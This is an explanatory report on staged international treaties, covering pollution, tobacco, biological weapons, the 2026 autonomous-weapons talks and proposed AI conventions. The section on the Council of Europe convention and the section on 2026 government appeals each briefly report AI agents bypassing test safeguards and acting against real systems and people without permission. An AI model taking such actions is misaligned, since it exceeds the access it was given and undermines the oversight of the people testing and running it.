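Byrne reports that some scholars think parties to the first sulphur protocol met its 30% target mainly through industrial decline and changes in energy policy unrelated to the protocol. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (2005), Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found that countries in the protocol cut their emissions substantially, but that the protocol had no discernible effect once the analysis accounted for the fact that countries already inclined to cut were the ones that joined.

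The protocol on nitrogen oxides did better. Espen Bratberg, Sigve Tjøtta and Torgeir Øines compared 25 European countries in *Do Voluntary International Environmental Agreements Work?* (2005) and estimated that emissions fell about two percentage points a year faster in those that signed. Alongside the protocol, twelve states declared that they would go further and cut nitrogen oxides by 30% by 1998, but according to Byrne only three of them did.

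Since the 1990s it has been even harder to separate the treaties' effect from that of EU law, which covers many of the same pollutants and can be enforced by the EU's court. Byrne therefore declines to give the regime an overall score. The strongest argument for the regime is that it produced agreement. The original convention set no numerical targets, but it led to eight further treaties and kept Cold War opponents talking in the process. Its protocols probably strengthened the case for cuts that some governments already wanted and influenced when they happened, but seem to have changed much less in countries whose governments did not want them.

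### Tobacco: firm duties in the first stage

The tobacco convention is closer to a hybrid convention than to the ozone or climate conventions. Some of its duties are as loose as theirs. Villalobos and Maas note that the measures a party adopts on price "may include" taxes. Other duties are specific and have deadlines. Within three years of the convention taking effect for a party, that party must require health warnings that cover at least 30% of the main surfaces of a cigarette packet. Within five years, it must ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship, or restrict them as far as its constitution allows.

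The convention entered into force for its first parties in February 2005, so their deadline for warnings was February 2008. That was less than five years after adoption, about as long as the ozone regime took to get from its convention to the first freeze on CFCs, and no protocol was necessary. This was probably because many governments already required warnings or wanted to. Requiring warnings to cover a percentage of a cigarette packet also places little burden on the state.

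The convention's only protocol, adopted in Seoul in 2012, deals with smuggling. Parties must license manufacturers, importers and exporters, and must make companies put a unique code on each packet so that officials can trace where it left the legal supply chain. They must also outlaw certain conduct and help each other investigate it. The subject suits a separate treaty because a country can print warnings on its own but needs its neighbours' records to trace a packet across a border. The parties agreed to negotiate the protocol in 2007, and it entered into force eleven years later. About 70 of the convention's 183 parties have joined it.

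Whether the firm duties reduced smoking is disputed. Steven Hoffman and colleagues, in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on Global Cigarette Consumption* (2019), found no sign that the convention had sped up the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption. Consumption fell faster in rich countries after 2003 and rose in poorer ones, where companies may have moved their marketing. Putting binding duties in the first stage saved years of negotiation but did not ensure that governments enforced them equally well.

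### Biological weapons: the protocol that never came

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It is not strictly a framework convention, because its central obligation, a ban on developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, was in the original text. It has no inspectors or other means of checking compliance, and a state that suspects another of a violation can do little more than consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, which had helped to draft the convention, ran a very large secret biological weapons programme for years after ratifying it.

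A verification protocol was supposed to fill this gap. The parties set up a negotiating group in 1994, and by the spring of 2001 its chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a complete draft of about 200 pages. States would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories and accepted visits to them. A new organisation would have investigated suspected breaches.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said that further changes to the text could not repair it. It argued that inspections would not catch a determined cheat, since equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and that visits would expose defence research and commercial secrets. Supporters answered that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already visited ordinary chemical plants without ruining the businesses, and that even imperfect checks would make cheating riskier.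 Under the consensus rule, an objection from a state as powerful as the United States was enough to block the draft without settling this disagreement. In December 2001 the United States also proposed ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year.

Talks on verification resumed only after the review conference of 2022, which created a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's mandate extends to "possible legally-binding measures", according to a United Nations record of the talks. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the group failed to adopt a final report in December 2025 and had to schedule more sessions.

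By 21 August 2026 it was much closer. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that the secretariat counted 93.5% of the draft text as agreed or nearly so. The draft would create two standing mechanisms, one for scientific advice and one for international cooperation. On verification, however, the nearly settled text only lists what future discussions might cover, a quarter of a century after delegates failed to adopt a complete treaty on it.

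The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic about an agreement in December, but warned in August that without one "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events also reports that some delegates have privately begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. An obvious candidate is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of biological weapons.

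### The cases that drop out of the comparison

The table of intervals omits the biological weapons protocol because it was never adopted. It also omits every other protocol that a convention's parties wanted but never got, so an average based on protocols in force will make staging look faster and more reliable than it is.

Some protocols are adopted but do not take effect. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which Villalobos and Maas cite as an example of a hybrid convention, has detailed rules on shipments but left liability for later. States adopted a liability protocol in 1999, but it has never received the twenty ratifications it needs. For many years, Hungary was the only party to a 2003 protocol on liability for industrial accidents that pollute shared rivers. Liability seems particularly hard to leave to a second stage, perhaps because a government can easily imagine that it,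 or one of its companies, will have to pay.

The median time to the first later protocol is 12 years across the six conventions in the table, but adding conventions that still have none raises it quickly. Adding one that has already gone longer without a later protocol than any of the six took raises the median to 12.8 years, and adding three raises it to 15.3. With six such conventions added, there would be no median, because half of the twelve would still have no later protocol.

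The number of failures depends on what one counts. The Council of Europe's 1995 convention on national minorities has "framework" in its title and no protocols, but its drafters meant governments to fill in the details through national law, so it hardly counts as a failure. A treaty can also gain its first protocol decades later. A survey in 1985 would have listed the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as having none. SIPRI's *Annex A. Arms control and disarmament agreements* (2018) records that the treaty acquired a protocol on environmental protection in 1991, which entered into force in 1998, thirty-eight years after states signed the treaty.

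## What happened when states sought a protocol on autonomous weapons?

In November 2026, governments tried to open negotiations on a protocol on autonomous weapons, AI systems that can find and attack a target without a person approving the attack. The protocol would have been added to an existing framework convention, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The parties had a small secretariat, five earlier protocols to copy and an agreed list of elements for a sixth, but they could not agree to negotiate it.

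### The convention and its five protocols

The convention's own articles set out when the treaty applies, how states join it and how they can add to it, and leave all weapons restrictions to the protocols. Protocol I bans weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays of the body. Protocol II limits the use of mines and booby traps, and Protocol III limits the use of incendiary weapons. The 1995 Protocol IV bans blinding lasers, and the 2003 Protocol V deals with shells and bombs left unexploded after a war. The United Nations' treaty record, *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*, lists 128 parties.

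Unlike the ozone and climate conventions, the CCW requires a joining state to accept at least two protocols. Every party therefore has some specific obligations, though it can choose the two protocols that burden it least. The United States joined in 1995 with Protocols I and II, and accepted those on incendiary weapons and lasers only in 2009.

The parties take decisions at their meetings by consensus, including the decision to start work on a new protocol.

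### The precedent of blinding lasers

Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons often cite the ban on blinding lasers, because states agreed to it before armies had used the lasers widely. Sweden and the Red Cross had promoted a ban since the 1980s. By 1995 the American army was developing portable lasers that could damage eyesight, and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. In September 1995 the US Defense Department renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently, and the CCW's parties adopted the ban as Protocol IV in Vienna the following month.

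The protocol bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, and forbids parties from transferring them to anyone. It does not ban making them, and it exempts blinding that happens as a side effect of lawful laser use, for example against an enemy's optical equipment. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide bombs.

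This shows that the CCW's parties can act early, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The banned weapon was easy to define by its purpose, and other weapons could supply most of its military value. The United States had also changed its policy before the conference, so the consensus rule was not much of an obstacle. Autonomy is harder to isolate, since software can add it to many existing weapons, and armies want it because an autonomous drone can keep attacking when the enemy jams its radio link. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed drones able to strike targets independently were already in use in a few conflict zones.

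### From discussion to a set of elements

The autonomous weapons talks began with a 2013 decision to hold an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up a formal expert group. The wording of the group's later mandates is in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025). The 2026 review conference added another mandate.

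| Year of decision | What the parties asked the experts or the group to do |
|---|---|
| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" in autonomous weapons |
| 2021 | "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Each new mandate set a more definite subject for the work, moving from questions to measures, then elements, then an instrument. But none contained the word "negotiate", and under the 2023 mandate, the elements were also not to prejudge the instrument's nature, meaning whether it would be legally binding.

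The thirteen years of talks included little formal meeting time. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the parties that it had met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026, or ten days a year, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group worked from a draft that he revised after each round. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention.

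Support for negotiating on this basis grew quickly. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reports that the number of states in favour rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in early 2026. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign briefing by Stop Killer Robots, counts 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of all parties to the convention. It also lists 130 countries that support a binding instrument of some kind. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, cautions against dividing states into supporters and opponents, because their positions vary more than their public statements suggest.

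The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair, the agreed elements describe the weapons, confirm that the laws of war apply to them, and require enough human judgement and control to comply with those laws. They also cover risk reduction and who is responsible when something goes wrong. Austria welcomed the result but complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. A person familiar with the talks told the Washington Post that American and Russian changes amounted to "death by a thousand paper cuts".

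Russia, which opposes new law, also joined the consensus on the elements. At a preparatory meeting the following week, its delegate said that existing law applied in full and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. A government with these views could accept the elements as long as they remained a report.

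### The review conference of November 2026

In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a mandate to negotiate a protocol. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes the plan. The expert group would have met for 25 days over three sessions in 2027, two and a half times its previous yearly rate, and then submitted a draft protocol to the parties' annual meeting later that year. The proposal listed no prohibitions; negotiators were to build on the September elements instead.

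At the conference in Geneva, the United States proposed a five-year mandate for a non-binding agreement, according to Reuters coverage summarised in Semblen's *UN Geneva talks on autonomous weapons rules* (2026). Britain, France and Germany wanted negotiations that left the legal status open. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, suggested two years to negotiate a binding protocol. The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient.

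The conference opened on 16 November without an agenda because Russia objected to letting observers such as the EU and campaign groups speak. Russia had used a similar tactic before. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the parties had to hold their 2024 annual meeting informally after Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless they restricted observers.

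*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final night. It appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome, and some of it describes closed meetings. At first, a clear majority of states supported a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday afternoon, a new draft suggested a "framework protocol". Løvold remarks that nobody seemed to know what this was, since the CCW is itself a framework convention. Such a protocol might have added another stage of general terms before any limits on the weapons.

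During the night the majority gave up the framework protocol, then the protocol, and then the presumption that the instrument would be a protocol. At about two in the morning the text still asked states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and its head of delegation said he had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three both had been removed from the text. The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

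ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, confirms that the parties are to develop a possible accord by 2028 and have not committed themselves to binding rules. The Guardian reported that the talks had collapsed, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry called the parties' decision a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

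António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026, but states agreed only to keep talking. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the outcome could look like a glass half full or half empty. Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." The Red Cross regretted that negotiations would not begin that year, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, complained that states had agreed to a fourteenth year of talks.

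The decision is somewhat better than another round of discussion, because the parties now have a drafting task and a date. The word "instrument" could also include a protocol. But a state that dislikes the draft can object while the group is writing it, and again when the parties decide whether to adopt it as a protocol. Russia and the United States have given no sign that they will be more willing to accept binding rules in 2028.

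### What the objectors gained from the consensus rule

Russia and the United States could have kept their own forces free of new obligations by declining to ratify the protocol. By using a veto to stop the negotiations, they prevented other states from making rules for themselves under the CCW.

They had reasons to care about such rules. A protocol with many members could have made a weapon harder to defend in public, and armies that fight alongside American forces would have had to work out which systems they could lawfully use together. Over time, courts and governments might also have cited the protocol as evidence of customary law.

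One argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps the main military powers in the talks. The best evidence is the September elements, because governments that disagree about much else accepted the same description of the weapons and the same requirement of human control. A text written only by supporters of a ban would have been stronger but would not have recorded what Russia was willing to accept. Britain and Russia both told the preparatory meeting that the CCW was the best forum for the subject, though for very different reasons.

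The existing forum may also have delayed other efforts. Russia's delegate said that discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, an argument that would have been harder to make without an existing forum. Governments that wanted a treaty spent more than a decade in these talks and began working on a draft text only in 2024, in a body where any one party could block the result. The 1979 air pollution regime has a similar consensus practice, but its reluctant states mostly stayed out of protocols and let the others proceed. The CCW's most powerful objectors have not shown the same restraint, so it would be unwise to choose a voting rule for a new AI treaty that relies on it.

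### Moving the talks elsewhere

The convention provides a partial way around its consensus rule. Article 8 allows any party to propose a new protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, the UN must convene a conference open to all states (English text printed in the East German law gazette, Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1984). A majority is now 65, and Stop Killer Robots counts 66 parties willing to negotiate on the draft text, only one more than needed. Some of those governments might hesitate to vote for a conference over American and Russian objections.

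Article 8 is also less helpful when states come to adopt a protocol. It requires a new protocol to be adopted "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus. Objectors could therefore argue that adopting a protocol requires consensus, even if a majority can call the conference.

The bans on antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions are the main precedents for negotiating outside the CCW. In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened the rules on mines in Protocol II, for example by requiring antipersonnel mines to be detectable, but did not ban them. That October Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and they adopted one in September 1997. In November 2006 the CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions and settled for more expert talks. Norway then started a separate process, which produced a ban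 in May 2008.

The large military powers kept working on a weaker cluster munitions protocol in the CCW. Their draft would have banned munitions made before 1980 and allowed many newer ones. In 2011 about fifty states refused to accept it because they thought it would undermine the 2008 ban. In that case, the states with stricter rules used the consensus rule to block the draft.

The UN General Assembly is another option, because it decides by vote. It cannot impose a treaty, but it can convene a negotiating conference or adopt a treaty text for states to ratify. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Talks on autonomous weapons also have broad support there. According to press reports collected by Semblen,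 163 states voted in October 2026 for a resolution calling for negotiations, with five against and nine abstentions. Some of the 163 may have supported talks only because they expected them to stay in the CCW.

Sceptics of all these routes can reply that a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the states that build the most advanced weapons. The landmine treaty provides evidence for both sides. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and many governments outside it stopped exporting them. But the United States, which never joined, sent antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland joined when they felt safe but have since left, citing the threat from Russia, which is also outside the treaty.

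A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be more fragile than the landmine ban. Countries with mines on their own soil gain from that ban whatever the large powers do, but a government that gives up autonomous weapons gains mainly if its likely enemies give them up too. The treaty would offer more if it restricted transfers. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, warned in September 2026 that the technology was spreading beyond a few advanced states. Members that make drones, sensors or targeting software could agree not to sell them for prohibited uses. That would do little to restrain Russia or the United States, but smaller armies and armed groups that cannot build such weapons could find them harder to obtain.

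## Which framework conventions on AI exist or have been proposed?

The talks on autonomous weapons cover one military use of AI. States have concluded only one framework convention on AI in general. The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how capable AI systems may become. Researchers in Canada have proposed a global convention that would lead to such limits. In September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister asked the UN to explore a global convention of some kind, but governments have not started negotiating one.

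### What the Council of Europe's convention requires

The Council of Europe set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a treaty on AI was feasible, and a second committee took over in 2022 to negotiate it. According to Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, serious talks began only in the spring of 2023 because European Commission officials deliberately slowed the process until EU governments had agreed on their instructions. The Council of Europe's ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, took part in the negotiations.

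Most of the duties in the Council of Europe's convention (2024) require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that serve a stated aim, such as transparency, accountability, equality or privacy. If an AI system could significantly affect human rights, the party must ensure that there is a record of how it works and is used, that the people affected have enough information to contest its decisions, and that they can complain to an authority. Parties must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks from AI, including, "where appropriate", testing systems before their first use.

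The word "maintain" matters because it lets a party meet these duties with laws it already has. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) confirms this and says that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations. A country with good laws on privacy and discrimination might need to change very little. The convention mainly makes clear that a government must still meet its existing obligations when it uses a machine to make a decision.

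Article 16 comes closest to limiting the use of AI. It requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A party that considers a ban and rejects it still complies. The biodiversity convention's clause on a biosafety protocol was just as weak, but a protocol followed.

As in the climate convention, the duty to report is firmer than the duties to act. Each party must report to the COP within two years of joining on how it applies the convention to public authorities and to companies.

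### Companies, security and research

The convention's rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government record, lists three such declarations. Norway will apply the obligations to companies, Ukraine will take other measures, and the EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, adopted in 2024.

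Private companies build nearly all frontier models, so this choice largely determines whether the convention matters for frontier AI. Hoxtell attributes it mainly to the United States. The Biden administration wanted a treaty on governments' own use of AI because Congress had not yet decided how to regulate companies. Canada, Japan and Britain also pressed for flexibility. Many EU governments accepted a weaker text, hoping to attract more members. They gave up little by doing so, because the AI Act would bind them anyway. Campaign groups warned that the result might be little more than a declaration of principles.

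The negotiators thus gave up depth for breadth but gained only limited breadth. China took no part in the talks and cannot simply join now. A state that did not help negotiate the convention needs an invitation, which requires the consent of every party and is possible only after the convention enters into force. Hoxtell reports that American officials saw the treaty partly as a tool in their contest with China, so they may not have seen China's absence as a loss.

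Two further exemptions exclude much of what governments and laboratories do with the most capable systems. The convention does not cover national defence at all. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, as long as those activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions.

The other exemption is for research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. For frontier AI this exemption may matter more than the one for security, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes reports from July 2026 in which the UK AI Security Institute and two developers disclosed that AI agents had acted without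 permission against real systems and people during tests. The institute alone recorded nineteen such events. A party could argue that an agent breaking into a company's computers does not interfere with human rights, but that argument would be much weaker if the agent took people's private data.

### No duty aimed at general-purpose models

Schwab and colleagues searched twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks. The jurisdictions include Kenya, Peru, Japan, Britain and the EU, which counts as one. Ten of them helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention or signed it. Schwab and colleagues found that the convention creates no duties specific to general-purpose models, because it covers AI systems in general.

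The treaty can still apply to frontier models. A chatbot built on one is an AI system under the treaty's definition, so the general duties on risk and transparency apply to it. Cass-Beggs and Clare, whose 2024 proposal for a global convention is described below, likewise note that this treaty could apply to the development of frontier models if a party chose to extend it to companies. But the treaty does not require parties to regulate the companies that train models based on what their models can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

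National law rarely fills the gap. Of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, only 22% were in binding law, and outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The EU's AI Act does require this for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train the model. But the EU's ratification of the convention added little to these duties. CADE's *EU moves to ratify international treaty on artificial intelligence and human rights* (2025) reports that the Commission planned to carry out the convention entirely through the AI Act and related laws.

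### Protocols, votes and entry into force

The preamble to the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence refers to the treaty's "framework character" and allows for "further instruments to address specific issues". The tasks of its Conference of the Parties include considering whether to supplement the treaty. Unlike the ozone and biodiversity conventions, however, the treaty has no article on how parties would adopt a protocol. The Council's parliamentary assembly (PACE) concluded that because the treaty is only a framework, it will need other instruments, binding or not, to deal with particular sectors or develop some of its provisions.

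The missing article need not prevent a protocol. The Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime has a similar clause on supplementing the treaty, and states have since adopted two protocols to it. The first, on racist material online, came fourteen months after the convention. Negotiators had kept the subject out of the main treaty largely because the United States could not reconcile such a rule with its law on free speech. This allowed the United States to join the convention without the protocol, which it did. The second protocol, on electronic evidence, did not follow until 2022.

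The AI convention's conference of the parties (COP) will be weaker than the climate COP in some respects. It has no yearly meeting, and convenes when the Council of Europe's Secretary General thinks it necessary or when a majority of parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers asks. Its interpretations of the treaty are only recommendations. It must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within a year of the convention's entry into force, so a single party could hold up the voting rule, as the oil exporters did in the climate talks.

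A dispute over votes is quite likely. CADE reports that the European Commission wants the EU to have 27 votes, one for each member state. If all twenty other signatories joined and had one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of 47 votes and could win any simple-majority vote alone, so the others have an obvious reason to refuse. If they do, the Commission may propose that EU countries also join individually.

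Overheid.nl lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, according to the Council of Europe (2026).

To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from members of the Council of Europe, followed by a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. Given the ratifications so far, the convention cannot enter into force before April 2027, nearly three years after its adoption. This would not be unusually slow, since the ozone convention took three and a half years. But by the same point after the ozone convention's adoption,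 states had adopted the Montreal Protocol, whereas no one has begun to negotiate a protocol on AI.

### A global convention with nine possible protocols

The most detailed plan for a global framework convention is *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) focus on problems that they think no government can solve alone. They want the convention to spread the benefits of AI, reduce risks that threaten the whole world, and give all countries a part in decisions that a few companies currently make.

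Cass-Beggs and colleagues sketch nine possible protocols. Three concern benefits, covering access to AI tools and skills, the use of AI for global public goods such as vaccines, and the sharing of income from AI. Four concern the risks of threats to public safety, the concentration of power, mass manipulation and military use. One of the last two would set up legitimate ways to decide on future AI, and the other would set up a worldwide discussion of machines that match human abilities or become sentient. The list is illustrative, and Cass-Beggs and colleagues accept that existing treaties or separate agreements may suit some subjects better.

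The convention would be short. It would state the aims and some principles and create a conference of the parties (COP), but leave other institutions to the protocols so that states could agree quickly. All the limits would also be in the protocols, unlike in the hybrid convention that Villalobos and Maas favour.

The range of subjects could help with bargaining. A poor country with no AI industry has little to gain from a treaty that only restricts AI, but it might join one that promised access or income. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that governments and companies are more likely to accept and honour a promise to share the gains from AI if they make it before the gains exist. Their example is a proposed "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away its profits above a very high level, such as 1% of world economic output. But if the benefits and the limits are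 in separate protocols, a state can accept the benefits and decline the limits. The ozone regime avoided this by putting the promise of help and the limits in the same protocol.

### The tiered safety protocol

Cass-Beggs and colleagues want states to negotiate the protocol on public safety early, because the possible harm is great and could come within a few years. They also expect it to be easier to agree on, since every society wants to avoid a catastrophe. The protocol would cover the use of AI as a weapon of mass harm and the loss of human control over AI. It would sort systems into four tiers by risk, meaning the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity.

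| Tier | Risk to global public safety | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible | No common restrictions; each country may regulate as it likes |
| 2 | Manageable | Developers and users need a licence that meets common standards |
| 3 | Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system |
| 4 | Unacceptable | Nobody may develop the system until adequate safeguards exist |

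National authorities could issue the licences for the second tier. To get one, a developer might have to protect its model's weights from determined hackers and let outsiders evaluate the model. The joint laboratory in the third tier is meant to end the race between companies or countries, which gives them an incentive to neglect safety. States would promise not to allow prohibited systems anywhere under their effective control, and to let inspectors monitor the relevant facilities.

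Five institutions would run the system. A council of governments would set the boundaries between tiers and decide on penalties, with advice from a scientific commission. An agency would write the licensing standards and monitor compliance, the laboratory would build the third-tier systems, and an adjudicator would settle disputes. States could adapt existing bodies for some of these roles.

The same protocol is meant to work whether AI advances slowly or quickly. If progress is slow and safety research goes well, nearly all systems would stay in the first two tiers, and the laboratory would have little to do. If capabilities grow quickly and nobody knows how to control the resulting systems, most advanced systems would move to the laboratory, and even the laboratory would hold back from the most powerful ones. The agency would also have to keep computing power away from anyone outside the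 system who might build a dangerous model.

For comparison, Cass-Beggs and colleagues cite nuclear power, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core typically has to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Suppose the council set the boundary of the fourth tier at the same figure, and evaluators put a new model's yearly risk of catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend relying on the most cautious estimates when scientists disagree, so the council would prohibit the model even though the lowest estimate is a tenth of the limit. This would give developers a strong reason to improve the measurement of risk. But a reactor accident is far less serious than a global catastrophe, so the council might well want a much lower figure, and evaluators cannot yet measure such small risks reliably. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are in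 their infancy.

The tiers would become binding limits only after the council had set the boundaries and someone had decided which systems belonged in each tier. Negotiators would therefore postpone the hardest question twice, first from the convention to the protocol and then from the protocol to the council. One advantage is that the council could change the boundaries without new ratifications, much as the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjust its limits. But the proposal does not specify how the council would vote. If decisions required consensus, a state with leading AI companies could keep the boundaries too high to affect those companies.

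The third tier would probably meet the most resistance. DuPont could accept limits on CFCs because it expected to sell the substitutes. An AI company whose best model moved into the third tier would have to stop developing it, and an international laboratory would take over the work. The company's government would lose whatever economic or military lead the model provided. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but Cass-Beggs and colleagues want it to apply to every country eventually, since a single country outside it could build a system that endangers the rest.

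They present this as preliminary and list serious obstacles, including rivalry between states and the lack of proven ways to monitor how developers use computing power worldwide. They also say they do not yet know how to persuade states to join institutions that could restrict their own AI industries. This last problem seems the most important, since the Montreal Protocol solved it with trade measures and money but the Kyoto Protocol did not.

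### What governments asked for in 2026

Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister, urged governments at the UN General Assembly on 26 September 2026 to consider every option, including a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He named three dangers: autonomous systems escaping control, criminals or terrorists using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and widespread political and economic disruption.

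Balakrishnan thought it "too late to call for a halt", given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money that companies stand to make from their frontier models. In this he differs from those who want a treaty that limits AI development immediately. He compared AI to a fast car, which needs good brakes as well as a powerful engine, and traffic lights that everyone understands once it leaves its own neighbourhood. He wanted "clear limits on what autonomous systems can do", tests before deployment and ways to intervene when a system misbehaves. A convention could include some of these from the start or leave them all to protocols, and Balakrishnan did not say which he preferred.

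He also suggested that the world may need a new institution for AI, and mentioned the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. The ITU mainly coordinates technical standards and radio frequencies, which countries follow because their networks would otherwise not connect. The IAEA's work includes inspecting nuclear plants under binding agreements with the states concerned. An AI body modelled on the ITU would be much easier to set up, but would do little to stop a government or company that gained from breaking the rules.

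Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework for AI in his speech to the UN. Neither country presented a draft text or a timetable.

Five days before Balakrishnan's speech, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal that Singapore also signed. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Turkey. It responds to recent cases in which AI systems bypassed test safeguards and accessed real systems without authorisation.

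The signatories asked companies for safety procedures with independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The text does not give this institution the power to stop the model's development.

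Garekar describes this appeal as a call for binding international oversight. The text is weaker than that. It mentions neither a treaty nor binding rules, and it uses the word "mandatory" only in its request to companies, so a government could sign it and still oppose a convention. But verification would be hard to organise without some binding agreement, since companies and states could otherwise turn inspectors away.

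The third initiative was a declaration that governments and companies signed together in Paris on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers are not on the list. Five of the nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) had also signed the September appeal.

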